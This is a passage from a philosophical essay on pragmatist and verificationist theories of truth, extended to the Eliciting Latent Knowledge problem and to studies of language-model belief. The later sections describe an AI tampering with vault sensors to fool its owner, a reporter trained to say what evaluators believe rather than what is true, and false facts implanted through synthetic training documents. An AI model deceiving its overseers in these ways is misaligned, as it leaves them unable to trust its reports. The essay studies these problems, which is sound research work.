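One commenter accepts something like this, holding that existence is a relation between things. On this view, the photon stops existing *relative to Yudkowsky* when it can no longer affect him, and whether it exists relative to anything else is "utterly irrelevant". But this doesn't help the director, who wants to know on launch day how things will go for the crew, not what will exist relative to her.

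Peirce's account of truth handles this case better. He defined truth as the opinion that all investigators are fated to reach, and Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, notes that people associate this definition with a rejection of truths that lie beyond all evidence. But anyone on board has plenty of evidence about the crew's survival, so a follower of Peirce on Earth can still say that the truth about the crew is what an investigator on the ship would find.

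### Caring about an elf

The director, like the lover of James's automatic sweetheart, cares about something she will never observe. People can care about any state of the world. One commenter imagines a sealed box in which a machine tortures someone for fifty years and then destroys all the evidence, and would still count this as very bad. So whether a claim is idle seems to depend on whose preferences we consider.

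We can make this precise. Let V(a, p) be the value of an action a if p is true, counting everything the agent cares about, whether or not anyone could observe it. The truth of p affects the choice between actions a and b only if

V(a, p) − V(b, p) ≠ V(a, not-p) − V(b, not-p).

If the two sides are equal, a beats b by the same amount whether p is true or false.

Suppose the short path is worth 10 to each of two villagers and the detour 9. The first villager would be delighted if an elf existed, and values that at 50. The second thinks it is very rude to walk through an elf, and values doing so at −4.

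| | Short path, elf | Detour, elf | Short path, no elf | Detour, no elf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delighted villager | 60 | 59 | 10 | 9 |
| Polite villager | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

A pragmatist can reply to the first villager that his preference can't guide his choices, because nothing he does affects the elf. The short path is better by 1 whether or not the elf is there. This reply doesn't work for the polite villager. She can't affect the elf either, but she can avoid walking through it, and she should take the detour if her credence in the elf is above 1/4.

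The pragmatist might say instead that her preference is incoherent. In the comments on *This Territory Does Not Exist*, its author compares valuing something incoherent to wanting 1 + 1 to equal "blrgh". But the villager can say exactly what she wants, which is to stay off the path if there is an elf on it, whereas nobody can say what would count as getting "blrgh". To show that her preference is incoherent, the pragmatist would first have to show that the elf sentence is meaningless, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

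Or the pragmatist could say that a preference has content only if some action affects the thing it is about. This condition allows the director's preference and excludes the villager's. It also excludes a widow's hope that her husband, who was lost at sea, died quickly. She can do nothing about how he died, and the hope may not guide any of her choices, but she knows what she is hoping for.

So a claim is idle only relative to a set of preferences. The polite villager raises the same problem for the gap thesis as the lonely one, whose hopes would, on that thesis, have given the elf claim a truth value. The inquiry thesis avoids this problem because what is worth investigating *should* depend on what people care about. If the polite villager's credence in the elf is one in a million, she can take the short path because the elf is improbable, not because the claim about it lacks a truth value.

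Even a claim we give a very low credence may matter to action when the stakes are enormous. Yudkowsky imagines undetectable demons who will torture an unimaginable number of people, somewhere we could never check, if anyone says "Niblick". With a credence of 10⁻³⁰ in the demons and 10⁴⁰ victims, the expected number of victims from saying the word is 10¹⁰. Yudkowsky admits that such cases break his principle in theory, but can't think of one that arises in practice. We could also imagine demons who torture people *unless* someone says the word, and we have no reason to think one kind of demon more likely than the other. But the two cancel out only if our credences in them are exactly equal, which is a demanding condition.

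Another commenter proposes ignoring any model of the world in which all actions are equally good, "Not as false, but as utterly useless." This is the inquiry thesis again, and the arithmetic supports it, because such a model adds the same amount to the expected value of every action and so never changes which action is best. The rule doesn't cover the demons, because they give people a reason to keep quiet.

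### A chocolate cake inside the Sun

In a sequel, *No Logical Positivist I*, Yudkowsky imagines that a chocolate cake suddenly forms at the centre of the Sun and then dissolves. *This Territory Does Not Exist* quotes his view that the claim is meaningful, untestable and almost certainly false. The claim takes concepts that people have already linked to experience, such as suns and cakes, and combines them in the familiar frameworks of space and time. Blackburn similarly builds the content of a sentence from its words.

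Yudkowsky then considers the alternative, that the centre of the Sun contained hydrogen, helium and a few other things at that moment. No test can distinguish this from the cake claim, so if being untestable makes one meaningless, both are meaningless. But the claim about hydrogen and helium follows from well-supported physics, and he concludes that it is meaningful and probably true.

The cake isn't quite as idle as the elf, because it changes the probabilities of some observations by a minute amount, as the very sleepy tigers do. A kilogram of the Sun's core produces a little under a billion neutrinos a second, and a cake in its place would produce none. By a rough calculation, fewer than one of the missing neutrinos each second would have passed through the Earth, where it would almost certainly have gone unnoticed.

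A commenter on a LessWrong rerun of *No Logical Positivist I* asks whether Yudkowsky is attacking a straw man, because positivism allows logical deduction. For example, "Chocolate cakes rarely materialize spontaneously" constrains what we will observe and implies that a cake probably isn't forming in the Sun now. The commenter may be right about the positivists, but Yudkowsky's argument still works against a pragmatist who requires every claim to make its own difference to action.

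*The Fabric of Real Things* (Yudkowsky, 2012) discusses a different requirement, that a statement must be about things we can find by tracing causal links forwards or backwards from ourselves in order to be true or false. Statements about the ship meet this requirement because we can trace links back to the shipyard and then forward to the ship. Statements about the cake in the Sun meet it because the Sun affects us. Statements about an elf with no causes and no effects don't meet it.

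This rule gives the claim about the ship a truth value and the claim about the elf none, as the pragmatist wanted. But it excludes the elf because the elf is isolated, not because the claim is useless, and it allows many other useless claims. It is also easy to evade. If the elf had visible parents and became undetectable on its tenth birthday, we could trace a link to it through them. The rule is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's earlier advice, because a claim that can't be true shouldn't have any probability of being true. Some commenters object that causation is a tool for people with limited knowledge. They say someone who knew every event in the history of the universe wouldn't need it, so it is an odd limit on what can be real.

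### The strong verificationist reply

*This Territory Does Not Exist* (2020) answers Yudkowsky by going further than most verificationists. Its author describes a world that has no causal connection with ours, and says it is meaningless to add that the described world "really exists", because this changes no one's expectations. The author then says the same about our own world, and accepts "electrons exist" only as shorthand for expecting experiences that fit a model containing electrons.

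On this view, "the photon exists" was already meaningless when the photon was on Earth, so nothing changes when it crosses the horizon and contact ends. But when a commenter asks about someone who rolls a six and then loses all memory of it, the author agrees that the statement about the six becomes meaningless, since it is "irrelevant to any future predictions". So on this view too, some statements can lose their meaning, presumably including those about the miller's sneezes.

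Yudkowsky asks whether it would be worth the effort to set up a colony beyond the horizon for the sake of the people who would live there. The author calls this a tough question but suspects that "it all adds up to normality". The author adds that helping a neighbour raises the same difficulty, because on this view it is also incoherent to ask whether a neighbour has inner experiences.

That is consistent, but it doesn't help the director choose an engine. Two models of the world predict the same experiences for her, but only one contains the crew after the crossing, and she would choose a different engine under each. If everything adds up to normality, she should buy the sturdy one, but predictions about her own experience give her no reason to. The author says in the comments that verificationism shouldn't affect anyone's decisions unless they depend on incoherent claims, and that decision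 theories which depend on such claims are "wrong in some sense". The director's decision depends on a claim of that kind, so the author would have to say that she is making some kind of mistake when she pays to keep a hundred people alive.

Other commenters object that the verification principle fails its own test. The author answers that the principle applies only to claims about what exists, and that it isn't such a claim itself. A critic calls this a dodge, which is partly fair. If an existence claim is meaningless because it doesn't affect what we expect, any other claim that doesn't affect what we expect should be meaningless too.

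Commenters also say we need an external world to explain why science works. The author replies that "observations are well predicted by inductive formulas" is just as good an explanation, but that sentence only restates the success the critics wanted to explain. Another objection in the LessWrong comments on *This Territory Does Not Exist* is that a verificationist has to argue against the main alternative, the view that meaning is a matter of language. The author holds that people can communicate successfully and still be wrong about which of their words mean anything.

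The author tried again a few weeks later in *The Short Case for Verificationism*, which relies on the physicist Max Tegmark's idea of a "level IV multiverse", in which every mathematically possible world exists.

1. We may be living in such a multiverse, and we can't know that we aren't.
2. If we are, each of us exists both in worlds where a given claim about what exists is true and in worlds where it is false, so the claim is meaningless.
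3. So we can't know that claims about what exists in our world are meaningful.

One commenter points out that this would show only that we can't know verificationism is false, not that it is true. The second step also assumes that all of someone's copies count as one observer. If they are separate people, each can say something true or false about the world around them.

### Map and territory

Writers on LessWrong often call a person's beliefs a map and the world the territory. *This Territory Does Not Exist* argues that the claim "X really exists" confuses the two. *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* objects to the distinction itself, because judging whether a map is accurate requires us to assume that a territory exists before we have any standard of truth by which to test that assumption. The author proposes dropping the assumption for simplicity and replacing the territory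 with experience.

A commenter responds with the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. If the grid measures N by N, a list of N² binary digits describes it completely at any moment. A big enough grid could contain creatures that think. None of them could write out the whole list, but one could be 99.99% confident that its entries always obey four rules.

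The post's author replies that the creature may be mistaken about the list, since it has only inferred it from inside its world. The author adds that we can picture the list only because we are outside the grid. The commenter answers that being less than certain of something doesn't make it nonsense. The commenter seems to have the stronger argument, because the creature can be mistaken about distant cells only if those cells are in some state.

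*Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth* (2015) argues that we never compare a model with reality, only with another model. Someone who says that a drawing puts a scar on the wrong side of a man's face is comparing the drawing with what they see, and vision is itself a model that the brain constructs. The paper concludes that truth should mean practical success, which we can measure. For example, to find the model that best keeps people alive, we could divide graduate students into groups, have each group follow a different model for 30 days and count the survivors.

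A commenter replies that "corresponds to reality" isn't necessarily a bad definition of truth just because we can't check directly whether a belief meets it. The commenter also asks whether testing a model by its success isn't itself a comparison between models. It seems to be, since we have to look at the graduate students to count them.

The spaceship raises a further problem for this proposal. The director wants the crew to live, so she succeeds only if they do, but she can't check whether they survived once they are beyond the horizon. If truth is success in achieving one's goals, there has to be a fact about the crew that settles whether she succeeded. A pragmatist could count only the successes that the director can check, but then she succeeds just as well with the cheap engine as with the sturdy one, and spends less.

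## An AI that guards a diamond and reports on it

The director of the spaceship mission couldn't check on her crew because they were too far away. An owner can also lose track of a diamond in her own vault if an AI controls everything she sees of it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such a case. It is a report for the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies how to make powerful AI systems safe.

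The vault has so many sensors, locks and traps that no person could operate them all, so an AI does it:

1. A component called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage it expects next.
2. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and a model learns to predict their judgments.
3. The AI searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best.

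But some sequences only look good. If a thief leaves with the diamond while a photograph of it covers the camera lens, the footage looks as good as if the AI had stopped him. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want her safety to depend on having more sensors than the AI can tamper with.

They point out that the predictor seems to have the information she lacks. It could hardly predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the thief has left unless something in its calculations reflected the photograph. They therefore consider adding a second component, the reporter, with access to those calculations, that would answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" The problem is how to train the reporter to pass on the predictor's information.

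### Two reporters with the same record

The obvious way to train the reporter is to ask it about simple situations, where people are sure what happened, and reward correct answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that this training could produce.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" models the predictor and a human observer as each having a network of variables linked by probabilities. The observer has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor may instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. The *direct translator* finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and converts its position into the observer's terms. The *human simulator* ignores the predictor's information about the diamond and calculates what a person who saw the footage and the actions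 would conclude.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is it there?" | Human simulator: "Is it there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and covers the lens with a photograph | Diamond | No | Yes |

If the training examples are all like the first two rows, both reporters get a perfect score. They differ only in the third row, the case where the owner needs help.

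A person could instead operate the vault herself, try to fool the observers, and supply the correct answers, since she knows what she did. This would penalise a reporter that copies an ordinary observer. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could pass by simulating a more thorough observer who considers every trick a human operator might think of. That reporter would still give wrong answers about tricks no human would think of.

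### Answers that people rate as true

Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) explains the same difficulty with a simpler example. Someone asks a language model what happens if you break a mirror, and it replies that you get seven years of bad luck. The model was trained to continue text, and text about broken mirrors often continues that way.

Its developers might reward the answer "Nothing; anyone who says otherwise is just superstitious" and penalise the one about bad luck. The model could then learn to give that first answer to every question, including one about sticking a fork in an electrical socket. More varied examples would correct that mistake. But as long as the developers' beliefs are right, every example fits both "tell the truth" and "say what the questioner believes".

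If the developers make mistakes, training favours the second rule. Suppose they mark 1,000 answers and are wrong about one. A model whose answers are always true matches 999 of their marks, while one whose answers follow the developers' beliefs matches all 1,000.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the AI's own model of the world. If a thief takes the diamond and the predictor misses the theft, the answer "yes, it's there" is honest but not truthful. They prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a capable enough AI with enough information, so developers might hope to teach honesty by rewarding truth.

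Two further results count against that hope. If the people or systems evaluating the answers make mistakes the AI can learn to predict, every AI that does as well as possible in training is an "evaluation simulator", which says what the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, an evaluation simulator and an honest AI do equally well in training, and no AI does better. A training method that selects only for performance in training may produce either.

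The second result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that an honest AI is unlikely. In practice, training may favour one kind of reporter, perhaps because it is simpler. The Astral Codex Ten essay explains that the direct translator might be simpler because it only has to convert a position that the predictor has already worked out, while the human simulator has to reproduce human reasoning. But if the predictor represents the diamond atom by atom, the conversion could be more complicated than the reasoning. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables, so the problem of conversion doesn't arise.

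### What the owner can do with the answer

Suppose a buyer offers the owner 100 for the diamond, and she must pay a penalty of 200 if she signs the contract and can't deliver it. The camera shows a diamond, but she has some doubts about it, so she is 90% confident that the diamond is there.

- If she signs without asking anyone, her expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70.
- If she asks a direct translator, and the predictor is right about the diamond, she will sign only when it is there. Her expected value is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the answer is worth 20.
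- If she asks a human simulator, it will say "yes" whether or not the diamond is there, because that is what someone watching the footage would conclude. She will sign either way, so the answer is worth nothing.

The human simulator can also do harm if she mistakes it for a direct translator. Suppose she could pay 5 to have somebody open the vault and look. An inspection would give her the same information as a direct translator, so it would raise her expected value from 70 to 85 after the fee. If she trusts the human simulator, she will skip the inspection and miss out on that gain of 15.

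Signing leads to a sale if the diamond is there and a penalty if it is gone, so whether the claim "the diamond is there" is true makes a large difference under the test by action. It would make no difference under a test that counted only the available images, because the owner's screen looks the same in either case.

The tests disagree because the first counts few observations. The claim passes the positivists' more generous test because the buyer will see whether the owner hands over a diamond. But the developers trained the reporter by the strict test, since they checked its answers only against what they could see.

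A pragmatist who says that true answers are the ones that work can't use performance in training to tell the two reporters apart, because both worked perfectly. To explain what is wrong with the human simulator, she has to say what *would* have happened if somebody had opened the vault. Peirce also appealed to what would have happened when he discussed a diamond in 1905.

### A replica that nobody could detect

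Now suppose the thief leaves a replica that no jeweller or instrument could ever distinguish from the original. The buyer will pay 100 for either stone, so the substitution makes no difference to the sale.

The question "Is the diamond still there?" now has two meanings. It can mean "Is there a diamond of that size and quality in the vault?", to which the answer is yes, or "Is the stone in the vault the one the owner put there?", to which the answer is no. Each of the two propositions has a truth value despite the ambiguity of the question.

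The second proposition can make a difference to action while the thief still has the original, because police who search his house will find a stone that wouldn't otherwise be there. If he has burned it and no trace remains, the proposition is in the same position as the one about the miller's sneezes. The owner may also want her grandmother's diamond rather than a copy, much as the spaceship's director wanted a forest that nobody would see.

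Leibniz's rule that indistinguishable states are the same state doesn't remove the difference either. The two vaults may be alike today, but only one has a history that includes a theft.

Christiano and colleagues use history in the same way. Suppose someone swaps a chair at 7:05 for another chosen to look identical. They say it would be plainly wrong to report that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That report would still be wrong if someone replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, although it is then less clear whether to call it the same chair. They want a reporter to distinguish the ordinary explanation of what the owner sees from the others, but don't need it to settle what "same" means.

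They treat one robbery as a borderline case, in which someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. At some point along the way, "this is the original diamond" may be neither true nor false. If so, that is because "original" is vague, and the claim would still be neither true nor false even if an insurance payment depended on the answer, as with the bet on the untossed coin.

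A perfect replica may also leave the reporter with nothing to report. The predictor needs to represent the exchange to predict footage of the theft, but it may not need to keep a record of it afterwards. If it keeps none, no reporter could recover the fact from it. Christiano and colleagues list informal signs that an AI "knows" a fact, including that the fact has observable effects and that it matters to how well the AI does in training. These are signs of knowledge, though they sound pragmatic. An AI can lack information about a theft that took place, so a claim that fails these tests can still be true or false.

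### What "true" could mean here

Intuitively, the direct translator reports correctly and the human simulator doesn't, but this claim needs a definition of correct translation, and Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no precise one. Their rough idea is that the predictor's variables correspond to reality, and reality corresponds to the human's variables, so a translation should combine these two correspondences.

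Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* examines that idea. Demski starts from the correspondence theory, but complains that the schema "the proposition that p is true if and only if p" names the correspondence without explaining it. He wants an account of truth so that he can give an account of meaning. On the view he calls truth-functional semantics, the conditions under which an assertion is true, false or perhaps "nonsensical" fully capture what it means. Two reporters could then mean different things by "yes" if different conditions made it true for each.

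To find those conditions, we might imagine an interpreter who knows every physical fact and looks for the facts that match each of the predictor's states. Demski objects that we would have to describe those facts in some vocabulary, so our account of meaning would depend on assumptions about what reality is made of. He prefers to imagine two ordinary thinkers, Alice and Bob. Alice judges whether Bob's beliefs are true by comparing them with her own, and she can be wrong. A commenter objects that this covers only agreement between Alice and Bob, not whether Bob's beliefs match reality. Demski had already granted that he still had to explain objective truth.

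He also considers a theory close to the pragmatist's, on which a predictor's hypotheses are true if they correctly predict what it will observe. He accepts this as a way to learn, but calls it solipsistic as a theory of truth because it leaves no room for truths about other people or external objects. The vault example supports this objection, because the predictor could always predict the right footage and the owner still wouldn't have the answer she wants. She needs a claim in terms that she and the AI can share, just as two people facing different ways can agree on which way is east but not on which way is left.

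Demski's own proposals draw on Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Roughly, someone knows that p if p is true, she believes it, she wouldn't believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true. Demski finds "would" troublesome. Suppose the predictor sees the first domino in a row fall and concludes that the last will fall too. If someone had secretly glued down the last domino, the predictor would still have expected it to fall, so on one reading it doesn't know that the last domino will fall. He therefore replaces "would" with probability, and asks how strongly "the reporter says X" correlates with X. He adds that a strong correlation in training may not last once the system is in use, and the human simulator is an example.

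From this Demski derives a theory of meaning, in which a belief means an event to the extent that it tracks that event. This resembles Ramsey's treatment of the chicken, but it depends on what the belief correlates with rather than on what makes actions succeed. The theory has an odd result for the vault, because the human simulator's "yes" tracks "the footage looks fine" better than it tracks "the diamond is there". So perhaps its "yes" means that the footage looks fine, and is true even when the diamond has gone. That is a fair description of the machine, but it doesn't give the owner what they asked for, which was whether the diamond is there. Demski grants that the theory doesn't fit how people usually talk about meaning, because it links a statement to a range of probabilities rather than to anything specific.

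According to inferentialism, a rival view, the meaning of a term depends only on its use. Someone who writes "@" wherever others write "2", and follows all the same rules, means two by "@". Demski thinks that inferentialism can be combined with truth conditions, but that most inferentialists give them up. He thinks a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel poses a difficulty for combining them. For any axiom system that meets some basic conditions, there is a sentence that means, roughly, "I am not provable", and the system can neither prove nor refute it. The sentence still seems true, so something beyond the rules of inference seems to make it true.

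In the comments, one participant suggests that the discussion leads towards pragmatism. Another replies that if knowledge is what the scientific community eventually agrees on, a pragmatist must deny that an AI could, even in principle, have knowledge beyond human science. This objection seems too quick against Peirce, whose investigators didn't have to be human and might well include the AI. The diamond's location also isn't beyond science, because anyone who opened the vault could see it.

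Another commenter proposes that a system contains knowledge if the agent who built it can use it to work out which actions will achieve the agent's goals. By this definition, a memory stick full of blueprints contains no knowledge in a lifeless universe. That may be a reasonable way to use "knowledge", but the blueprints could still be accurate or inaccurate.

### Models that report on themselves

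Researchers have recently tested whether language models can report what happens inside them. Most of these experiments concern a model's claims about itself, while the owner's question is about a diamond, but both the researchers and the owner have to tell a report from a good guess.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained a model to make decisions that followed certain preferences, then asked it about those preferences in a separate conversation. They didn't explicitly train it to describe itself. At one stage of training, the model scored 0.92 on its decisions and 0.83 on faithfulness, the match between what it said about itself and what it did. During training, the model acted on its preferences long before it reported them faithfully. The researchers also ask whether a report is *grounded*, meaning that it has the same immediate cause inside the model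 as the behaviour. A report could match the behaviour by luck or inference without being grounded.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests grounding more directly. The researchers altered a model's hidden states while leaving its input text unchanged, then asked the model whether anything had been altered and where. A model that relied only on the text would have no evidence of the alteration, just as the human simulator has no evidence beyond the footage. The researchers also varied the position of the alteration and intervened on the components that seemed to produce the answers. Their results support a causal link from the hidden states to the reports.

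There is evidence that some reports depend on internal states, but they may contain very little information. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites a finding by Lederman and Mahowald that a model can detect an internal change without identifying what has changed. It also cites work in which classifiers given only a model's input did as well as the model in several tests of introspection. A correct report in those tests is therefore no evidence that the model used information about its internal states.

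Other researchers train models to give such reports. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) presents a way to teach models to describe their internal procedures accurately, and warns that people must always check the descriptions by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. Several studies of this kind found that models explain their own internals better than other models can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) replies that this follows from how the models are built, because a model already uses its own internal code, while another model first has to learn it. That may be right about introspection, but it wouldn't matter to the owner of the vault, who needs a reporter that translates the predictor's states correctly, whether or not it counts as introspective.

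*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the direct translator and the human simulator. In its method, developers train a model under oversight of varying quality and include that quality in the model's input. When they use the model, they ask for the answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. For the vault, the training answers might come from someone with one camera, someone with ten, and someone standing beside the pedestal. The developers would then ask for the answer of an evaluator who misses nothing.

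If this worked, the owner would learn about the photograph on the lens. She would still be getting what an ideal evaluator would conclude, which for Peirce is all that truth is. In the replica case, though, that conclusion could differ from the truth. Even the most careful evaluator would conclude that nobody had touched the diamond if she arrived after the thief had burned the original and every trace had gone. To get the right answer, the developers would have to imagine an evaluator who was in the vault on the night of the theft.

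## What a language model believes, and what it only stores

The owner of the vault wanted information that her AI had recorded but might not report. An AI could also record something accurately and never use it. Would it believe what it had recorded, or only store it, as an encyclopedia does?

This question is easy to confuse with the one about idle claims. The elf claim is idle because its truth would change no outcome, whereas an internal state is idle if it changes nothing the system does. A villager who is cheered by believing in the elf has a state that affects his mood and conversation, although the elf affects nothing. A language model, by contrast, might record that a certain mushroom is deadly and never use the record, although the poison matters a great deal to anyone who picks it.

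Researchers can test whether an internal state affects a model's output by altering the state and seeing whether the output changes, but no experiment can show whether the elf claim has a truth value.

### What a probe picks up

A language model converts text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation. The last layer gives each possible next word a probability. A probe classifies the text as true or false using only the numbers from one layer.

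In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained early probes on sentences they had collected, such as "Penguins can fly", and the probes were highly accurate on that collection. But Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that it contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve.

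A probe could fail in this way if it picked up how often words occur together. "Paris" often appears near "capital of France", so the probe would mark both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state should meet before we call it a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

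- Accuracy: the readings should mostly be right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the readings should fit together. If the model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the reading.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and any other subject.
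- Use: the model should rely on the state to work out its output, in the way that a believer relies on a belief.

Researchers can only check accuracy on well-settled facts, where "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online", so accuracy alone can't show which one a probe detects. Coherence can't rule out such alternatives either, because "believed by most Westerners" may be about as coherent as "true". Uniformity is required partly for the researchers' convenience, since a signal that changed from topic to topic would be hard to read.

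The use criterion connects the account with pragmatism. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model normally recommends the umbrella. If it recommends the newspaper after researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

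### A signal that changes nothing

Imagine a probe that reads 1,000 sentences, half of them true, and classifies 950 correctly. Let h be the list of numbers that the model computes for a sentence. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, which gives a score written w·h, and it classifies the sentence as true if the score is high enough. If we scale the weights so that w·w = 1, we can remove the signal by replacing h with

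h′ = h − (w·h)w.

The probe's score is now w·h′ = w·h − (w·h)(w·w) = 0 for every sentence, so it must label them all the same way and is right about exactly 500.

We then ask the model whether each sentence is true. Here are invented results for two models:

| | Probe's correct readings | Model A's correct answers | Model B's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 950 | 900 | 900 |
| The probe's signal removed | 500 | 900 | 620 |
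| An unrelated signal of the same size removed | 950 | 900 | 895 |

Suppose each of Model A's 1,000 answers stays the same, not just the total. Then the signal carried accurate information, but the model didn't use it to answer. Model B did rely on its signal, and the last row makes it unlikely that tampering alone made its answers worse.

The result for Model A doesn't show that it has no beliefs about these sentences. It may hold the same information in another form, which would explain how it still gets 900 answers right. It might also use the signal for a task nobody tried, such as writing dialogue for a liar. Peirce thought a habit depends on how it would lead someone to act in any circumstances that might arise, and no experiment can cover them all. So it is safer to conclude only that the signal is idle for this task.

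The signal may also be useful to people even if the model never uses it, since they could check the model's answers by reading the probe.

What the experiment shows about the model doesn't affect which of the 1,000 sentences are true. We had to know which 500 were true before we could say that the probe was 95% accurate. A pragmatist can therefore define belief by its use without defining truth that way.

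### Training a model on a false fact

Removing a signal tests one small part of a model. Researchers can also give the model a new belief and see how far it spreads. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this to Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false facts, usually one at a time. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F.

They compared three methods. They told the model the false fact in its instructions, they edited the parts of the model associated with the subject, or they trained it on 40,000 machine-written documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. They then measured three things:

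1. Whether the model used the fact in other tasks. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
2. Whether it stood by the fact when challenged. They told it that its training had included something false, or had a second model argue with it for four turns.
3. Whether it represented the fact internally in the way it represented facts it already knew.

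Instructions and document training both led the model to use most of the false facts in other tasks, but editing did not. When challenged, the instructed model often gave up its claims, while the document-trained model usually defended them and even tried to persuade its opponent. Asking a document-trained model to think for longer made almost no difference.

Standard truth probes would have missed the difference between the first and last of these methods. They tended to classify the false facts as true in the instructed model too, although that model often abandoned them under pressure.

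Slocum and colleagues also trained more demanding probes to distinguish implanted false facts from genuine ones. In a smaller model, these probes picked out most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news about events after the model's original training. The researchers warn that the probes may have detected something other than disbelief. The machine-written documents used to implant the falsehoods contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of this. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, such a difference would count as disbelief only if the model used it as disbelief, for example by hesitating to rely on the fact.

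One implanted falsehood was that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. Doubling the distance between two bodies would then cut the force between them to an eighth, rather than to a quarter as it really does. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the error in a text that stated the law, it said the law was false.

There may be no definite answer to whether this model believes the law. It has some of the habits of a believer and lacks others, like the man who says that women are his intellectual equals but is readier to see brilliance in men. Borderline cases like this lead people to accept truth-value gaps. But the gap would be in the claim "the model believes that gravity follows an inverse-cube law", because "believes" is vague, and not in the law itself, which is false.

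In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to accept any fact placed between special tags in its instructions. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in tags before each document, and then tested it on facts it hadn't seen. They counted an answer as a sign of belief if it agreed with the fact and didn't cite the tags or the instructions as its source.

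| Number of facts in training | Rate of belief on simple questions about new facts |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |

From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase raised the rate by about 0.1. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so the rate may be lower for other kinds of facts, as it was on two public collections. The model was also easier to argue out of a false fact than a model trained only on documents about that fact.

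Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean "behaves as if it believes". To look beyond behaviour, they measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up in the model's middle layers as it answered. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact, but not when the trained model did.

They then rewarded the model for using a fact without mentioning its source, which raised its score on several tests. As they point out, this made the score harder to trust, because they had trained the model on the behaviour they were using as evidence. The human simulator in the vault also earned a perfect record by learning what its trainers rewarded.

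The first of Slocum's three tests would be hard to run on a belief in an undetectable elf, which none of these experiments implanted. A false baking temperature changes the correct code for controlling an oven, but an elf changes the right answer to hardly anything except questions about elves, such as how many creatures live on the path. The model could still use its belief by mentioning the elf to visitors and defending its existence in an argument. So a claim can be idle even when a belief in it meets the standard of use.

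### Truth as the standard of belief

Some philosophers think that use isn't enough for belief. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) say that belief differs from other mental states in its standard of correctness, which is truth. If a man imagines that he is the head chef of a French restaurant when he isn't, nothing is wrong with his imagining, but if he believes it, his belief is defective, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen.

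This directly contradicts James's test by expedience, and it also applies to idle beliefs. If there is no elf, the villager's belief in one is defective, even though it cheers him and never lets him down. Under the gap thesis, we couldn't call the belief defective for being false, because it would be neither true nor false.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if it contains an accurate picture of the world:

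1. Training adjusts the model's internal states so that they help it predict the next word in its training data.
2. A state therefore does its job if it improves those predictions, whether or not it represents the world truly. A false picture that was simpler and predicted the text better would be doing its job perfectly.
3. So truth is not the standard of correctness for these states, and they are not beliefs.

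They think further training can change this. If people rate the model's answers partly for truthfulness, and training adjusts the model to earn better ratings, truth may become a standard for its internal states. A chatbot could then have beliefs, even though the text predictor it was trained from had none.

The two accounts can conflict over the same model. A text predictor might contain a signal that is accurate, coherent, uniform and essential to its output. Herrmann and Levinstein would call that signal belief-like, but Hofweber and colleagues would consider it only a useful record.

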